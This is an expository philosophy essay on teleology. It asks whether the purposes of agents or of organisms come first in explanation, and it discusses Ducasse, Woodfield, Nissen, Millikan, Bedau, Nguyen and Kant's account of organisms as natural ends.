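# Whether the Purposes of Agents or the Purposes of Organisms Come First in Explanation

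## Two kinds of explanation and what it means for one to come first

A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves or aims at (*telos* is Greek for an end). People often explain one another, and living things in general, this way. McDonough (2020) opens the *Introduction* to his collection *Teleology: A History* with examples: children go to zoos to see animals, hippos lie in mud to cool themselves, and a lion's teeth are for tearing flesh. The zoo visit has an intentional explanation, one that cites what somebody wants, believes or intends. The teeth have no wants, but they too seem to be for something. Philosophers disagree about how these two kinds of purpose are related. Some think that organisms and their parts have purposes only in a sense derived from the purposes of minds. Others think that minds have purposes because they belong to living things, which already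 had purposes. Still others think that neither kind depends on the other.

### A kettle, a heart and a bacterium

A woman fills a kettle to make tea. Her heart beats to circulate her blood. A bacterium in a drop of water swims towards the side with more sugar, to feed.

Each of these explanations cites an end that comes later than the thing it explains, if it comes at all. The power may fail before the water boils, the heart may quiver and move no blood, and the sugar may have washed away by the time the bacterium arrives. The explanations still hold in such cases. The woman filled the kettle to make tea, even if nobody drank any. Because the end can fail to come about, we can speak of success and failure, which makes no sense for most of what happens in the world. Mark Okrent, in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar rusts in response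 to water vapour more reliably than the lion responds to a buffalo, but a bar that stays free of rust has not failed at anything.

It is odd to explain something by an end that may never exist. McDonough gives the example of a child who goes to the kitchen for a cookie when there are none. Okrent answers that Aristotle's final cause was never a cause in the modern sense, since a merely possible state of affairs cannot make anything happen. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why teleology remains controversial in biology: it appears to involve backwards causation, it brings in a special life force, it conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and it attributes minds to things that have none. Colin Allen and Jacob Neal discuss his list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), whose current version dates from February 2026.

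The woman wanted tea before she touched the kettle, so her desire can cause her action even though the tea cannot. The heart has no such desire. Either something else takes the desire's place, or explaining the heart by its purpose is a loose way of talking, or teleological explanation never needed a cause of this kind. Much of the dispute is about which of these is right.

The bacterium is hard to classify because, like the woman, it is a whole living thing that moves about and steers, but few people would say it thinks about sugar. Okrent holds that plants and wasps act to reach goals but lack beliefs and desires, because they do not adjust flexibly to new conditions or correct their mistakes as mistakes. He thinks lions do both. By that test, the bacterium belongs with plants and wasps.

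### Functions, goals and ways of going wrong

A function is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. A goal is what the behaviour of a whole system aims at. In a bacterium, the flagellum has a function, which is to drive the cell, and the swimming cell has a goal, if anything there does. Either can be present without the other. A heart keeps serving its function while its owner sleeps and pursues nothing, and a person can adopt a goal, such as holding her breath for two minutes, that none of her organs is there to serve.

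Okrent finds a further difference between the function of a heart and the goal of a lion. A healthy heart always works to pump blood, but a healthy lion hunts buffalo only some of the time. She leaves them alone when she is asleep, not hungry, or facing a whole herd. Something in the lion must therefore differ between the times she hunts and the times she does not, and Okrent takes this to be a desire. That difference alone may not be enough to show a desire, since her blood sugar also differs between those times. Still, explaining the lion's goal requires some inner state that varies, and explaining the heart's function does not.

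A part can have effects, even useful ones, that are not its functions. Hearts make a thumping noise, for example, and noses hold up glasses. A function also sets a standard that the part can fail to meet. A part malfunctions when it has a function it cannot perform. A standard example is a heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, which may not circulate enough blood to keep the body alive. A doctor will say that such a heart is malfunctioning, which can be true only if the heart still has the function it cannot perform.

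Whether a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping depends on the theory. In Robert Cummins's 1975 analysis, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. He accepts that the damaged heart lacks the function and sees no need for an account of malfunction. Philosophers who define functions by the history of natural selection can say that the damaged heart still has the function for which selection favoured its ancestors. Paul Sheldon Davies objects that if organs are sorted into kinds by function, an organ that cannot pump is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by making structure one of the conditions for being a heart.

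This dispute bears directly on minds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen and Neal quote Arno Wouters's wish to free the study of biological function "from the yoke of the philosophy of mind". Sullivan-Bissett grants that biologists might manage without the concept of malfunction, but she thinks philosophers who hope to explain minds in biological terms cannot. Beliefs can be false, so if they are biological states of some kind, something in biology has to be capable of error.

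Failing to reach a goal, by contrast, need not involve a malfunction. Nothing in the woman has malfunctioned if a power cut leaves her without tea, or if she fills the kettle wrongly believing that there is tea in the cupboard. In the second case she has made a mistake, but her action was right for the world as she took it to be. Okrent's lion can be mistaken in the same way. She crouches in the grass when she perceives the buffalo to be upwind of her, and her perception explains the crouching whether or not the buffalo is actually upwind. It is much less clear that a bacterium is ever mistaken, as opposed to unlucky.

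Purposes also differ in where they come from. A cardboard box in the bedroom of McDonough's son once held shoes and now holds Legos. Its purpose changed when somebody found a new use for it, though the box itself stayed the same. This is an extrinsic purpose, one that a thing gets from its maker or user. When the boy goes to his room to play with the Legos, his purpose is intrinsic, meaning that it is his own. Hearts fit neither model comfortably, because they have no users in the way that boxes do and no wants in the way that boys do.

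### Being about something

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the aboutness of mental states, which includes beliefs about Paris and fears of dogs as well as intentions. An end can enter an explanation through this aboutness when a system has a desire, an intention or some other inner state about it. This report calls such an end, like the woman's tea, a represented end. Whether every purpose depends on a represented end, even indirectly, is nearly the whole question. McDonough notes that even the Lego box may need one indirectly, because it has its purpose only through a boy's thoughts. If hearts had their purpose in the same way, some mind would have to have thought about blood for them to have it.

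Intensionality, with an *s*, is different from intentionality. A description is intensional if replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing can turn it from true to false. Okrent's lion wants to eat the meat, which is poisoned. In this case the meat is the poison, but it is false that she wants to eat the poison, because she wants it *as* meat. Many philosophers have treated this selectiveness as a mark of the mental, because it seems to reflect how the creature takes things to be.

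A purpose can fit an event under one description and not another even when the explanation doesn't appeal to a point of view. The same contraction of the heart pushes blood and makes a thump, but the heart's function is to push blood, not to thump. Likewise, if the sugar contained an antibiotic, the bacterium would be swimming towards it to feed, not to die. If Okrent is right, the lion also perceives the stuff as meat, and this internal state accounts for the difference in her case. The selectiveness alone does not show that there is such a state.

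### Four ways of coming first

"Which comes first?" can mean at least four things, and a traffic jam is enough to separate them.

- *Conceptual priority*: A comes before B if nobody could define or understand B without A. Nobody could understand what a traffic jam is without the idea of vehicles.
- *Epistemic priority*: A comes before B if people come to know or recognise B by way of A. Someone who hears about the jam on the radio knows of it before knowing of any particular car in it, and infers the cars from the jam.
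- *Metaphysical priority*: A comes before B if B exists in virtue of A. The jam exists in virtue of the cars and where they are standing.
- *Priority in time*: A comes before B if A was there earlier. The cars were on the road before there was a jam.

Here the epistemic order is the reverse of the other three. This is common, and it is a reason to be wary of arguments that move from one sense of priority to another without further premises. Priority in time is the least informative of the four, because one thing can come before another without the later one depending on it. Bread is older than printing, for example, but printing does not depend on bread. Almost everyone in this dispute, apart from those who believe in a divine designer, agrees that bacteria were swimming towards food long before anything had intentions, but that alone does not show that intentions depend on the purposes of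 organisms.

Two terms from the American philosopher Robert Brandom make the most common mistake easy to see. One notion is *sense dependent* on another if nobody could grasp it without grasping the other. It is *reference dependent* on the other if it could not apply to anything unless the other applied to something. Okrent illustrates the difference with the word "pleasant". Suppose it means "would cause pleasure in organisms like human beings if they came across it". Nobody could understand the word without understanding such organisms and their pleasure, so it is sense dependent on those notions. But even if the organisms had never existed, a warm breeze on an empty planet would still be pleasant, because it would have caused pleasure if anyone had been there to feel it. "Pleasant" is therefore not reference dependent on those notions.

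The example depends on the word "would". If the definition were "does cause pleasure in somebody", nothing on the empty planet would be pleasant. The example shows that sense dependence does not always imply reference dependence. We can find out whether it does for a given pair of notions only by examining the definition.

Functions might be related to intentions as the pleasant is to pleasure. Suppose "the heart is for pumping blood" means roughly that the heart is the sort of thing a sensible designer would have made to pump blood. Then nobody could understand functions without understanding intentions, so intentions would be conceptually prior. Functions could still have existed before minds, because a fish's heart could be for pumping blood even in a world where nobody had ever designed anything.

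The reverse inference is no better. Okrent holds that there are no desires without natural ends, meaning the ends an organism has simply as the living thing it is. If he is right, desires are reference dependent on such ends. Yet people explained one another's actions by desires, and understood perfectly well what they were doing, before anyone knew what the heart was for. (Reference dependence is not quite metaphysical priority either. There are no parents without children and no children without parents, so the dependence runs both ways and gives no order at all. "In virtue of" has a direction, and a philosopher who claims it has to argue for the direction separately.)

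The history of words can mislead in a related way. In their survey of the literature, *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* (1994), the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff quote Cummins's observation that talk of functions may well have started where people had designers and users in mind, while the analyses that scientists now favour make no reference to intentions. If he is right about the analyses, the old association with designers came first only in time. Philosophers who put minds first will dispute his claim about the analyses and say that they still refer to intentions implicitly.

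### How the question arose

In the *Phaedo*, Plato has Socrates complain in prison about thinkers who would explain his sitting there by his bones and sinews, without mentioning that he thought it right to stay. In the *Timaeus*, Plato gave the whole world the kind of explanation Socrates wanted. A divine craftsman, the Demiurge, made the world after an ideal model, so the purposes of living things come from a mind outside them. Aristotle also thought living things have purposes, but he didn't attribute them to a craftsman. On his account, an acorn becomes an oak through a principle of change within it, and no mind needs to have the oak in view. Robert Pasnau argues in McDonough's collection that later medieval philosophers tended to side with Plato on this, despite their loyalty to Aristotle. Thomas Aquinas reasoned that things in nature act for ends, that nothing can act for an end unless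 something designed it to, and that nothing in nature designs natural things, so their designer must be supernatural. Okrent points out that Aristotle would have rejected the premise that acting for an end requires a designer. Philosophers with no interest in the theology still argue over that premise.

Seventeenth-century physics cast doubt on the other premise, that things in nature act for ends. If laws and earlier conditions determine what happens next, mentioning ends seems to add nothing. Human action is part of nature too, and Baruch Spinoza concluded that purposes are an illusion everywhere, including in people. The break with ends was less complete than is usually said. McDonough finds teleological reasoning throughout William Harvey's anatomy, a systematic defence of it in Robert Boyle, and an attempt by Pierre Maupertuis to give ends a role in mathematical physics. When William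 Paley published his *Natural Theology* in 1802, a benevolent designer was still the best explanation available for how well organisms fit their way of life. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, explained the same adaptation without a designer. His contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed purposes from biology or given them a sound basis, and Allen and Neal describe a disagreement that continues today.

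### The labels and the three families of view

Allen and Bekoff sort the modern literature by whether it treats teleology in biology as independent of teleology in psychology. Teleomentalists say it is not, because they take the intentions and goals of minds as the model for every other purpose. A rock on a desk, for example, has the function of a paperweight only because somebody meant it to hold the papers down. When people say that a heart has a purpose, teleomentalists can take the claim literally and posit a mind behind the purpose, as creationists do. They can also take it literally and call it false wherever the organism has too little psychology of its own, or they can treat it as metaphor. Teleonaturalists think biological teleology is independent, and they look for facts about organisms that make claims about biological purposes true without mentioning minds.

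A teleonaturalist need not put organisms first. Someone who is a teleonaturalist about hearts may have no opinion on where intentions come from, or may think they need a separate account. Ruth Millikan makes the large additional claim that thought and belief can be explained as biological phenomena. She has to be a teleonaturalist, since her explanation would otherwise be circular. Mark Bedau is harder to classify. He distinguishes three grades of teleology: a thing may merely have good effects, selection may have preserved it for effects that happen to be good, or someone may have anticipated the good and acted for it. He considers only the last "full-blooded" and finds none of it in nature outside minds. Allen and Bekoff class him as a naturalist because he thinks objective values may be part of the natural order, although his account of full-blooded teleology sounds like teleomentalism.

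Naturalists now get most of the attention among philosophers of biology. The 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* had sections on both teleomentalism and teleonaturalism. In the February 2026 version, Allen and Neal concentrate on naturalistic accounts because they find the liveliest debates there, and they mention teleomentalism only as the position that naturalists reject. This is evidence of where people are working, but it does not refute teleomentalism. Allen and Bekoff remarked in their survey that teleomentalism seemed better established among philosophers who do not work on biology.

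Views on which kind of purpose comes first can usefully be divided into three families. Not all of these views use "first" in the same sense, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Family of views | What comes first | What happens to the other kind of purpose | Sense of priority at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional-first view (teleomentalism) | The represented ends of minded agents | Organisms and their parts have purposes from a designer, or by metaphor, or not at all | Usually conceptual; epistemic where people read purposes into organisms from their own case; metaphysical where a designer confers them |
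| Organism-first view | The functions and goals of living things | Desires and intentions grow out of the ends that a creature has as a living thing | Chiefly metaphysical, with priority in time as support; conceptual only in some versions |
| Neither-first view | Neither kind of purpose | Both are cases of one general pattern, or each stands on its own | No conceptual or metaphysical priority between the two; organisms may still come earlier in time |

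## The argument that purposes belong first to minds

The woman's desire for tea can cause her to fill the kettle, and the heart has no such desire. Defenders of the intentional-first view think this difference shows where purposes really belong. Their main argument has five steps:

1. When people explain something by an end, the end often does not exist yet, and it may never exist.
2. Something that does not exist cannot cause anything.
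3. To explain why something happened is to cite something that helped to cause it.
4. A desire or intention exists beforehand and has the end as its content.
5. So an end can explain something only by way of a mind that represents it.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Step 3 often goes unstated, and anyone who agrees with Aristotle that ends explain without being causes in the modern sense will reject it. The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 shows that a mind can connect an end to what happens, but step 5 requires that nothing else can.

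### Ducasse's version

C. J. Ducasse gave an early and careful version of the argument in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, a short paper from the mid-1920s. He was answering E. R. Guthrie, who had defended purpose as a respectable category of explanation in psychology. Ducasse agreed, but he thought Guthrie saw purposes in too many places.

His argument starts from what an explanation is. To explain a fact, he says, we suppose another fact that would have been enough to bring it about under a law we already know. If somebody shook the tree, that explains why an apple fell. The law has to be a real connection, not just a statistical pattern. All ruminants have cloven hoofs, so someone who sees cloven hoofs may guess that the animal chews the cud, but chewing the cud doesn't explain the hoofs.

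The law that a plant will live only if it has moisture lets us infer the moisture from the living plant. But the plant's living doesn't explain why the moisture is there, because it depends on the moisture, does nothing to bring it about, and comes later. Ducasse asks how a fact that has not yet occurred could cause one that already has. He says the Devil then whispers that some intelligence must have known what the plant needed, wanted it to live, and supplied the moisture.

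Ducasse thinks this is sometimes exactly right, as it is about a gardener with a watering can. But the explanation then relies on a different law, that an agent who desires a result and believes it depends on a certain act is likely to perform the act. The plant's future life matters only as something the gardener wants and believes to depend on the water, so the explanation holds even if the plant dies the next day. Explanations that appeal to a mind therefore avoid the first two steps of the argument.

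Ducasse then defines a purposive act by three conditions: the agent believes in a law connecting the act with a result, desires that result, and acts because of the belief and desire together. The third condition is needed because someone can have the belief and the desire but act for another reason. The woman may want tea and know how to make it, but fill the kettle to water her geraniums.

Even the three together may not be enough. Suppose the thought of tea excites her so much that she drops the kettle under a running tap. Her belief and desire have caused the kettle to fill, but she did not fill it to make tea. Defenders of the analysis have to add that the belief and desire cause the act in the right way, and it is hard to say what that way is without mentioning purposes again.

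The definition excludes much that others call purposive. One example, which Guthrie had borrowed from the physiologist J. S. Haldane, is bodily balances that restore themselves when disturbed, such as the proportion of salts in the blood. Ducasse compares these balances to a water tank with a ball float. When somebody draws off water, the ball sinks and opens the intake pipe, and the tank refills. The drop in water level causes its own correction, and nobody supposes that the tank is trying to stay full. He says that if we don't know the mechanism that regulates the blood, we may conclude only that we don't know the explanation. We call the restored balance an "end" rather than an "effect" because we care about it.

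He also warns that healthy animals can be misleading evidence of purpose. A pious man noticed that all the soldiers in a hospital ward had wounds in non-vital organs and took this for God's mercy, but the soldiers with wounds in vital organs had died. Similarly, any animal that is well today must somehow have kept its blood in balance, or it would be sick or dead, but it doesn't follow that anything was aiming at its health.

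Ducasse also excludes the squirrel that stores nuts. Nobody, he thinks, would claim that the squirrel believes the nuts will save it from starving next winter, or that it now desires not to starve then. A prospector digging for gold does have the corresponding belief and desire, so his digging is purposive. Ducasse seems right about next winter, but this leaves open whether the squirrel has some nearer purpose, such as getting this nut into that hole. His test applies to an act together with a particular end, so an animal that fails it for one end may pass it for another.

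Ducasse's account does not require a soul or even consciousness. He says it makes no essential difference whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of neurons and nerve currents. If they are neural mechanisms, an act is purposive when those mechanisms produce it. Teleology and mechanism are compatible on his view, so the woman could still have had a purpose in filling the kettle even if we had a complete wiring diagram of her brain. He thinks teleology got its bad name because people habitually invented an agent to suit the case at hand, usually God, without independent evidence that the agent existed.

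Ducasse's argument is convincing as far as it concerns the future. A heart's next beat cannot explain why the heart is there. But past beats can be causes. Animals have hearts today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept alive the animals that passed them on. Selected-effect accounts of function start from this fact, and none of the first four steps of his argument excludes it. Ducasse classes evolutionary explanation as a mechanical rival to explanation by purpose, but this follows from his definition of a purposive act, not from his point about time. Someone who thinks that a history of useful effects is enough for a purpose can accept everything he says about the plant and the moisture.

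### From the kettle to the heart

Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) is a book-length attempt to start from the mental case and work outwards. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, describes his project as a search for the necessary and sufficient conditions for using sentences with "in order to" and equivalent phrases. So Woodfield is asking what such sentences mean. In outline, he answers with a different clause for each kind of case:

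- *Behaviour*: an agent does something in order to reach a goal if she does it because she wants the goal and believes that doing it will help to bring it about.
- *Artefacts*: a thing is for a certain use if somebody made it or put it there because they believed it would contribute to something they wanted.
- *Organs*: an organ does what it does for the sake of an end if it does it because this contributes to the end, and the end is good for the organism.

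All three clauses use the idea of the good. On this view, to want something is to see it as good in some way. When the woman fills the kettle, she thinks that filling it will contribute to something good. The people who made the kettle thought the same about its spout and handle. The third clause replaces this kind of thought with a fact about the organism. Woodfield claims that the heart beats because its beating contributes to something good for the body.

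The clauses give sensible results in ordinary cases. If the woman props a door open with her kettle, the kettle gains a second use, because she put it there believing it would hold the door. A heart's thumping may help a doctor find a faulty valve, which is good for the patient, but hearts don't thump because it helps doctors, so thumping is not a function. The causal part alone would give a tumour a function in the patient if it persists because it draws blood to itself, but the requirement of goodness excludes this case.

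The word "because" is hard to apply to the heart. In the woman's case, her belief and desire are the cause, but a heart has neither, so it is unclear how the goodness of circulation could make anything happen. If Woodfield has no answer, the problem of ends that do not yet exist returns for hearts. If he answers that natural selection preserved hearts for their good effects, the explanation no longer depends on any likeness between hearts and minds, and a teleonaturalist could accept the third clause as it stands. The intentional-first view then keeps only a claim about understanding, that we grasp what it is for a heart to be *for* something by adapting what we already know about people.

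The account needs a further extension to cover whole animals and machines, since a bacterium does not want sugar in the way the woman wants tea. Woodfield allows that a system can have a goal in a wider sense if its inner states are enough like desires, but it is hard to say how much likeness is enough. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a minimum. He denies that a vending machine wants a nickel, because it never does what it "thinks" will bring it one. It changes state when a coin arrives, but it does nothing to get one. He thinks thermostats come closer, though he advises caution about them too. By the same standard, a bacterium might have a goal, since it swims to the sugar. Whether it "thinks", even in this loose sense, that swimming will get it there depends on what we require of a thought.

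### Nissen on the language of biology

Lowell Nissen defends a stricter view in *Four Ways of Eliminating Mind from Teleology* (1993) and in his book *Teleological Language in the Life Sciences* (1997). His opponents try to define purposes without mentioning minds. Critics usually attack such a definition by finding something that satisfies it but has no purpose. Ducasse's tank is one such case against definitions in terms of feedback, and a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after every push, is another. Bedau uses the marble against these definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, but he doesn't conclude that purposes require minds, and that conclusion wouldn't follow. Refuting one definition doesn't refute the others, so a mentalist needs a positive reason to think that every definition without minds will fail.

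Allen and Bekoff report that Nissen saw an obvious difficulty for his own side. Some organisms seem to pursue goals although they lack the mental life needed to be the source of them. Nissen answers that teleological statements about these "lower organisms" imply an external source of purpose where there is none. On this account, it is false to say that ants lay a trail in order to guide other ants to food, because the statement implies a mind that meant the trail to do so, and no such mind exists. Nissen thinks that only his analysis explains why teleological language remains controversial in the life sciences.

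That last claim is weak, because the worries Mayr lists, such as backwards causation and life forces, already explain why biologists might quarrel over teleology. The controversy might also persist because many people wrongly believe that purposes require minds. Allen and Bekoff object more directly that some claims about the functions of ants' behaviour are appropriate and literally true, and that Nissen simply declines to take them at face value.

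Biologists' practice gives some support to this objection. Allen and Bekoff found that research papers seldom state a trait's function outright but often imply it. A textbook discussion of Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, for example, includes the hypothesis that the parents remove white eggshells to protect their young. A zoologist who learned that gulls never think about predators would not withdraw this hypothesis, even though it sounds like a description of people tidying up to protect their children. She would want to know whether broods did worse when the shells stayed in the nest. If that is the evidence that counts for or against the hypothesis, it is hard to see how the hypothesis could imply that a mind planned the removal.

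Nissen could answer that the zoologist is speaking loosely, like an astronomer who says that the sun has set, and that the hypothesis she tests is a paraphrase that doesn't refer to minds. This is a fair answer. Philosophers who treat biological teleology as metaphor usually think that biology could drop it without essential loss, according to the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleology in biology. But if the paraphrase is enough for the science, the claim that organisms have no purposes is only about the word "purpose", and biologists can go on explaining eggshells exactly as before.

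Samir Okasha's *Goal attributions in biology* (2022) distinguishes three ways to regard statements that attribute goals to organisms. They might be literally true, they might express a human bias that science should get rid of, or they might be a useful heuristic. Nissen's analysis rules out the first for ants but leaves open the choice between the other two. People can also give different answers for different teleological words. Allen and Bekoff suggest that the psychiatrist John Bowlby may have been a mentalist about design but not about function. He defined a function as a consequence that a system appears "as though designed" to achieve, so the function may be real even though the design is only apparent.

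### Whose mind is it?

If a heart's purpose depends on a mind, that mind is unlikely to be the heart's owner's, because embryos have beating hearts before they have thoughts. The remaining candidates are people who observe the organism, or somebody who made it.

Bedau criticised mentalism by name in *Against Mentalism in Teleology* (1990). Anthony Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, cites that paper against views that make it up to us whether something has a purpose. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives three objections to a view of this kind, that a system is goal-directed only relative to human interest in it. First, the view implies that nothing would have had goals if humans had never existed. Second, people take no interest in most of the goals in nature, and there are surely forms of life that nobody will ever discover. Third, a person may care very much whether a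 marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but the marble still has no goal.

A mentalist can answer the first two by suggesting that a system has a goal if it would interest people who came across it, just as a breeze on an empty planet would please people who felt it. Undiscovered organisms could then have goals. This doesn't solve the problem of the marble, which would also interest somebody. I think the mentalist's only good answer to the marble is Ducasse's, which denies that an observer's interest ever creates a purpose. Ducasse recognises only the purposes of agents who act on their own beliefs and desires. He would agree with Bedau about the marble and accept that undiscovered bacteria have no goals.

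The drawback of that answer is clear in an example that both philosophers use. Bedau describes how a mammal's kidneys and muscles keep the water in its blood at about 90 per cent, the kidneys by removing water and the muscles by releasing it. He considers this a clear case of a goal-directed system. For Ducasse, this regulation is no more purposive than the refilling of a tank. They disagree about which examples a theory of purpose has to accommodate. The argument from ends that do not yet exist cannot settle this disagreement, because both philosophers can describe the whole process without letting the future cause anything.

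A maker's intention looks like a more promising source of purpose than an observer's interest, since intentions do give kettles and watches their purposes. Nguyen argues against extending this to organisms with a thought experiment in which biologists build a living cell, Eve, from non-living molecules. One part of the cell takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair. This part seems to have the function of running Eve's metabolism, but a mentalist can say that it has this function only because Eve's makers intended it.

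Nguyen therefore adds a second cell. Alice, an expert at making such cells, hits her head and comes to believe that the part that runs metabolism stores information, and vice versa. She still remembers how to put the molecules together, and she builds Steve, an exact physical copy of Eve. A builder who thought doors were for light and windows for coming and going could still build a normal house in the same way. Alice intends the metabolic part of Steve to store information, but Steve would die without its contribution to his metabolism, just as Eve would. Nguyen concludes that its function is to run the metabolism.

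The mentalist's best answer is that Alice has two intentions, a mistaken one about this particular part and a general one that whatever runs the metabolism should run it. Nguyen grants that she may have both, but replies that his argument needs only the first. That seems too quick, because the general intention could still give the part its function. But we can change the story so that Alice lacks the general intention, perhaps because she copies an old recipe and has forgotten that cells have a metabolism. The same part would still keep Steve alive. Anyone who thinks the part has a function in that version is no longer relying on Alice's mind to explain that function.

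### What Harvey knew

William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart drives blood round the body. He did this by studying hearts and vessels, and he did not need to find out what any mind had intended. If "the heart is for pumping blood" is partly a statement about a mind, it is puzzling that he could establish it this way.

Philosophers first used Harvey against definitions of function that mention natural selection. Millikan lists Larry Wright, Christopher Boorse, Ernest Nagel, and John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter as critics who objected either that Harvey knew nothing about natural selection or that such definitions would make evolutionary theory true by definition. She replies that these criticisms work only against analyses of the concept of function, whereas her own definition is meant to resemble the chemist's definition of water as H₂O. People recognised water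 for thousands of years without knowing what it was made of, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what made it one.

This reply would not work well for mentalists. Chemists could define water as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen because they found both in it. To define the heart's function in the same way, a mentalist would have to find a mind behind the heart, and the only candidate is a divine designer. Harvey may well have believed that God designed the heart, but his conclusion about what the heart is for doesn't depend on that belief, since an atheist can repeat his work and reach the same conclusion.

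A better answer concerns only concepts. Harvey understood the heart by treating it as something like a pump, which is a thing people make for a purpose. Perhaps neither he nor the atheist could have understood what it meant for the heart to be "for" anything without knowing what it is to make or use something for a reason. Functions would then be sense dependent on intentions but not reference dependent on them, as the pleasant is on pleasure. Harvey's discovery would be consistent with this view, since he needed only the idea of a designer and no evidence of one. Millikan rejects this style of analysis, but she credits Woodfield and Wright with spelling out the analogies that people often have in the backs of their minds when they talk about functions. These analogies are weaker evidence than the mentalist needs, however, because they may have helped people to form the concept without being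 part of what it now means.

### Whether representing an end already takes a function

Step 4 of the argument assumes that a state of the woman's mind can have tea as its content, an idea so familiar that the assumption is easy to miss. Her desire is presumably also a state of her brain, and something has to make that state a desire for tea rather than for coffee or for nothing.

Whatever gives mental states their content must also account for success and failure. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that beliefs can be true or false, desires satisfied or unsatisfied, and motor instructions well or badly executed. Teleological theories of content try to explain these standards by the functions of the states or of the systems that produce and use them. If such a theory is right, the mentalist's argument faces a circularity problem.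 The mentalist explains functions by purposes in minds, but those purposes depend on represented ends, which in turn depend on functions.

Millikan holds a view of this sort. She thinks that intentions have biological functions of their own, which coincide with what the person consciously intends. In her view, philosophers find it natural to start from minds because they assume that a person's intentions are simply given to her in consciousness, so that nothing about her history could help to settle what she intends. Millikan rejects this assumption. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge have argued that what people mean by a word depends partly on their relations to the world around them, and she asks why historical relations should be less suited to this role than other relations. She too treats conscious action as a paradigm of purpose, but only as one among several.

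The boldest answer open to a mentalist is that content needs no explanation from outside the mind. A mentalist could also look for a theory that explains content without functions. Such theories exist, though they too have to account for error. The simplest answer is to accept Millikan's functions but deny that they are purposes. On this view, a selected effect is just an effect with a certain history, and purposes begin when a system built from parts with such effects comes to represent an end.

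This last answer escapes the circle, but a mentalist who gives it can no longer say that success and failure originate in minds. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, argues that things nobody made can literally have purposes only if nature contains norms that do not depend on psychological agents. A mentalist who uses functions to explain how beliefs can be false has already accepted such norms, although she can still reserve the word "purpose" for minds.

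The mentalist also has to decide what counts as representing. Arguably, every living thing, including plants and bacteria, has representations on theories like Millikan's or Fred Dretske's, while only humans do on theories like those of Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. If she accepts the broader standard, a bacterium may well represent the sugar, and saying that purposes belong first to minds comes close to saying that they belong first to living things. If she accepts the stricter one, Okrent's lion has no purpose in hunting the buffalo, and a child who cannot yet talk may have no purposes either. Ducasse attributes purposes to the prospector but not to the squirrel, so he needs a standard between these two, which he does not supply.

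### The kind of priority at stake

The argument from ends that do not yet exist concerns what must exist for an end to explain anything, so if it were sound, it would support metaphysical priority. An end would explain something because a mind represents it, and a world without minds would contain no purposes. But it would not follow that we must think of minds to understand or recognise a purpose.

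Taken strictly, the argument rules out the purposes of organisms rather than making them secondary, because a heart has no mind to represent its end. To give hearts derived purposes, a mentalist must add either a designer, whose intentions would make minds metaphysically prior, or an analogy with human action such as Woodfield's, which would make them only conceptually prior. Positing a designer is the stronger claim, and few philosophers of biology now want to defend it.

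## Kant and Searle on purposes read into organisms

A philosopher who thinks purposes belong first to minds can treat talk of what hearts are for as an analogy with human action. Immanuel Kant developed this idea in the late eighteenth century. He thought people cannot study organisms without thinking of them as purposive, although this gives them no knowledge of what made organisms as they are. In the 1990s the American philosopher John Searle also argued that we read purposes into organisms, but for a simpler reason. He thinks a function is a cause to which somebody has added a value.

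### Kant's tree

Kant's main discussion is in the *Critique of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the second half of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Like Ducasse after him, he thinks that an end can help cause something through somebody's idea of that end, as the idea of rent leads an owner to build a house. Kant thinks there are only two kinds of causal connection, this one and the ordinary kind, in which no idea of the effect plays a part.

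In *On the use of teleological principles in philosophy* (1788), an essay mainly about human races, Kant argued that we experience causes that work through ideas only in our own understanding and will. If we imagine a power that works towards ends without intention, he thought, we have made up something of which experience gives no example.

Organisms seem to be natural ends, meaning things that are both products of nature and ends. Suppose a traveller finds a regular hexagon in the sand on an apparently deserted shore. Wind, waves or animals' feet could conceivably have made it, but this seems so unlikely that he concludes a person was there. The form of a tree also seems far too unlikely for the ordinary laws of matter to explain, but trees come from other trees, and no person makes them. Kant says provisionally that a thing is a natural end if it is "cause and effect of itself".

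A tree fits this description in three ways. It produces other trees of its species, so the species keeps itself going. It also produces itself as an individual, because it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material. Finally, its parts depend on one another, since the tree grows the leaves but dies if it repeatedly loses them. A bud grafted from one tree onto another grows into a branch of the bud's own kind, so Kant says we can think of every twig as a separate tree that lives on its host.

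In a watch, each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel made any of the others. A watch also does not produce more watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. Kant concludes that a natural end has to meet two conditions. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, which is true of watches too, and they must produce one another, which is true only of organisms. The maker's idea of the whole watch caused its parts to be as they are, whereas the idea of the whole tree is only something that a person studying the tree uses to make sense of it.

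Kant then compares this self-producing power with art and with life. He thinks the comparison with art is inadequate, since an artist stands outside the work. The comparison with life may be closer, but then we must either credit bare matter with life, which he thinks contradicts what matter is, or add a soul. A soul that uses the body as its instrument needs a body that is already organised, and a soul that builds the body is another artist outside its work. Strictly speaking, he says, the organisation of nature is not like any causality we know, and he allows only "a remote analogy with our own causality in accordance with ends".

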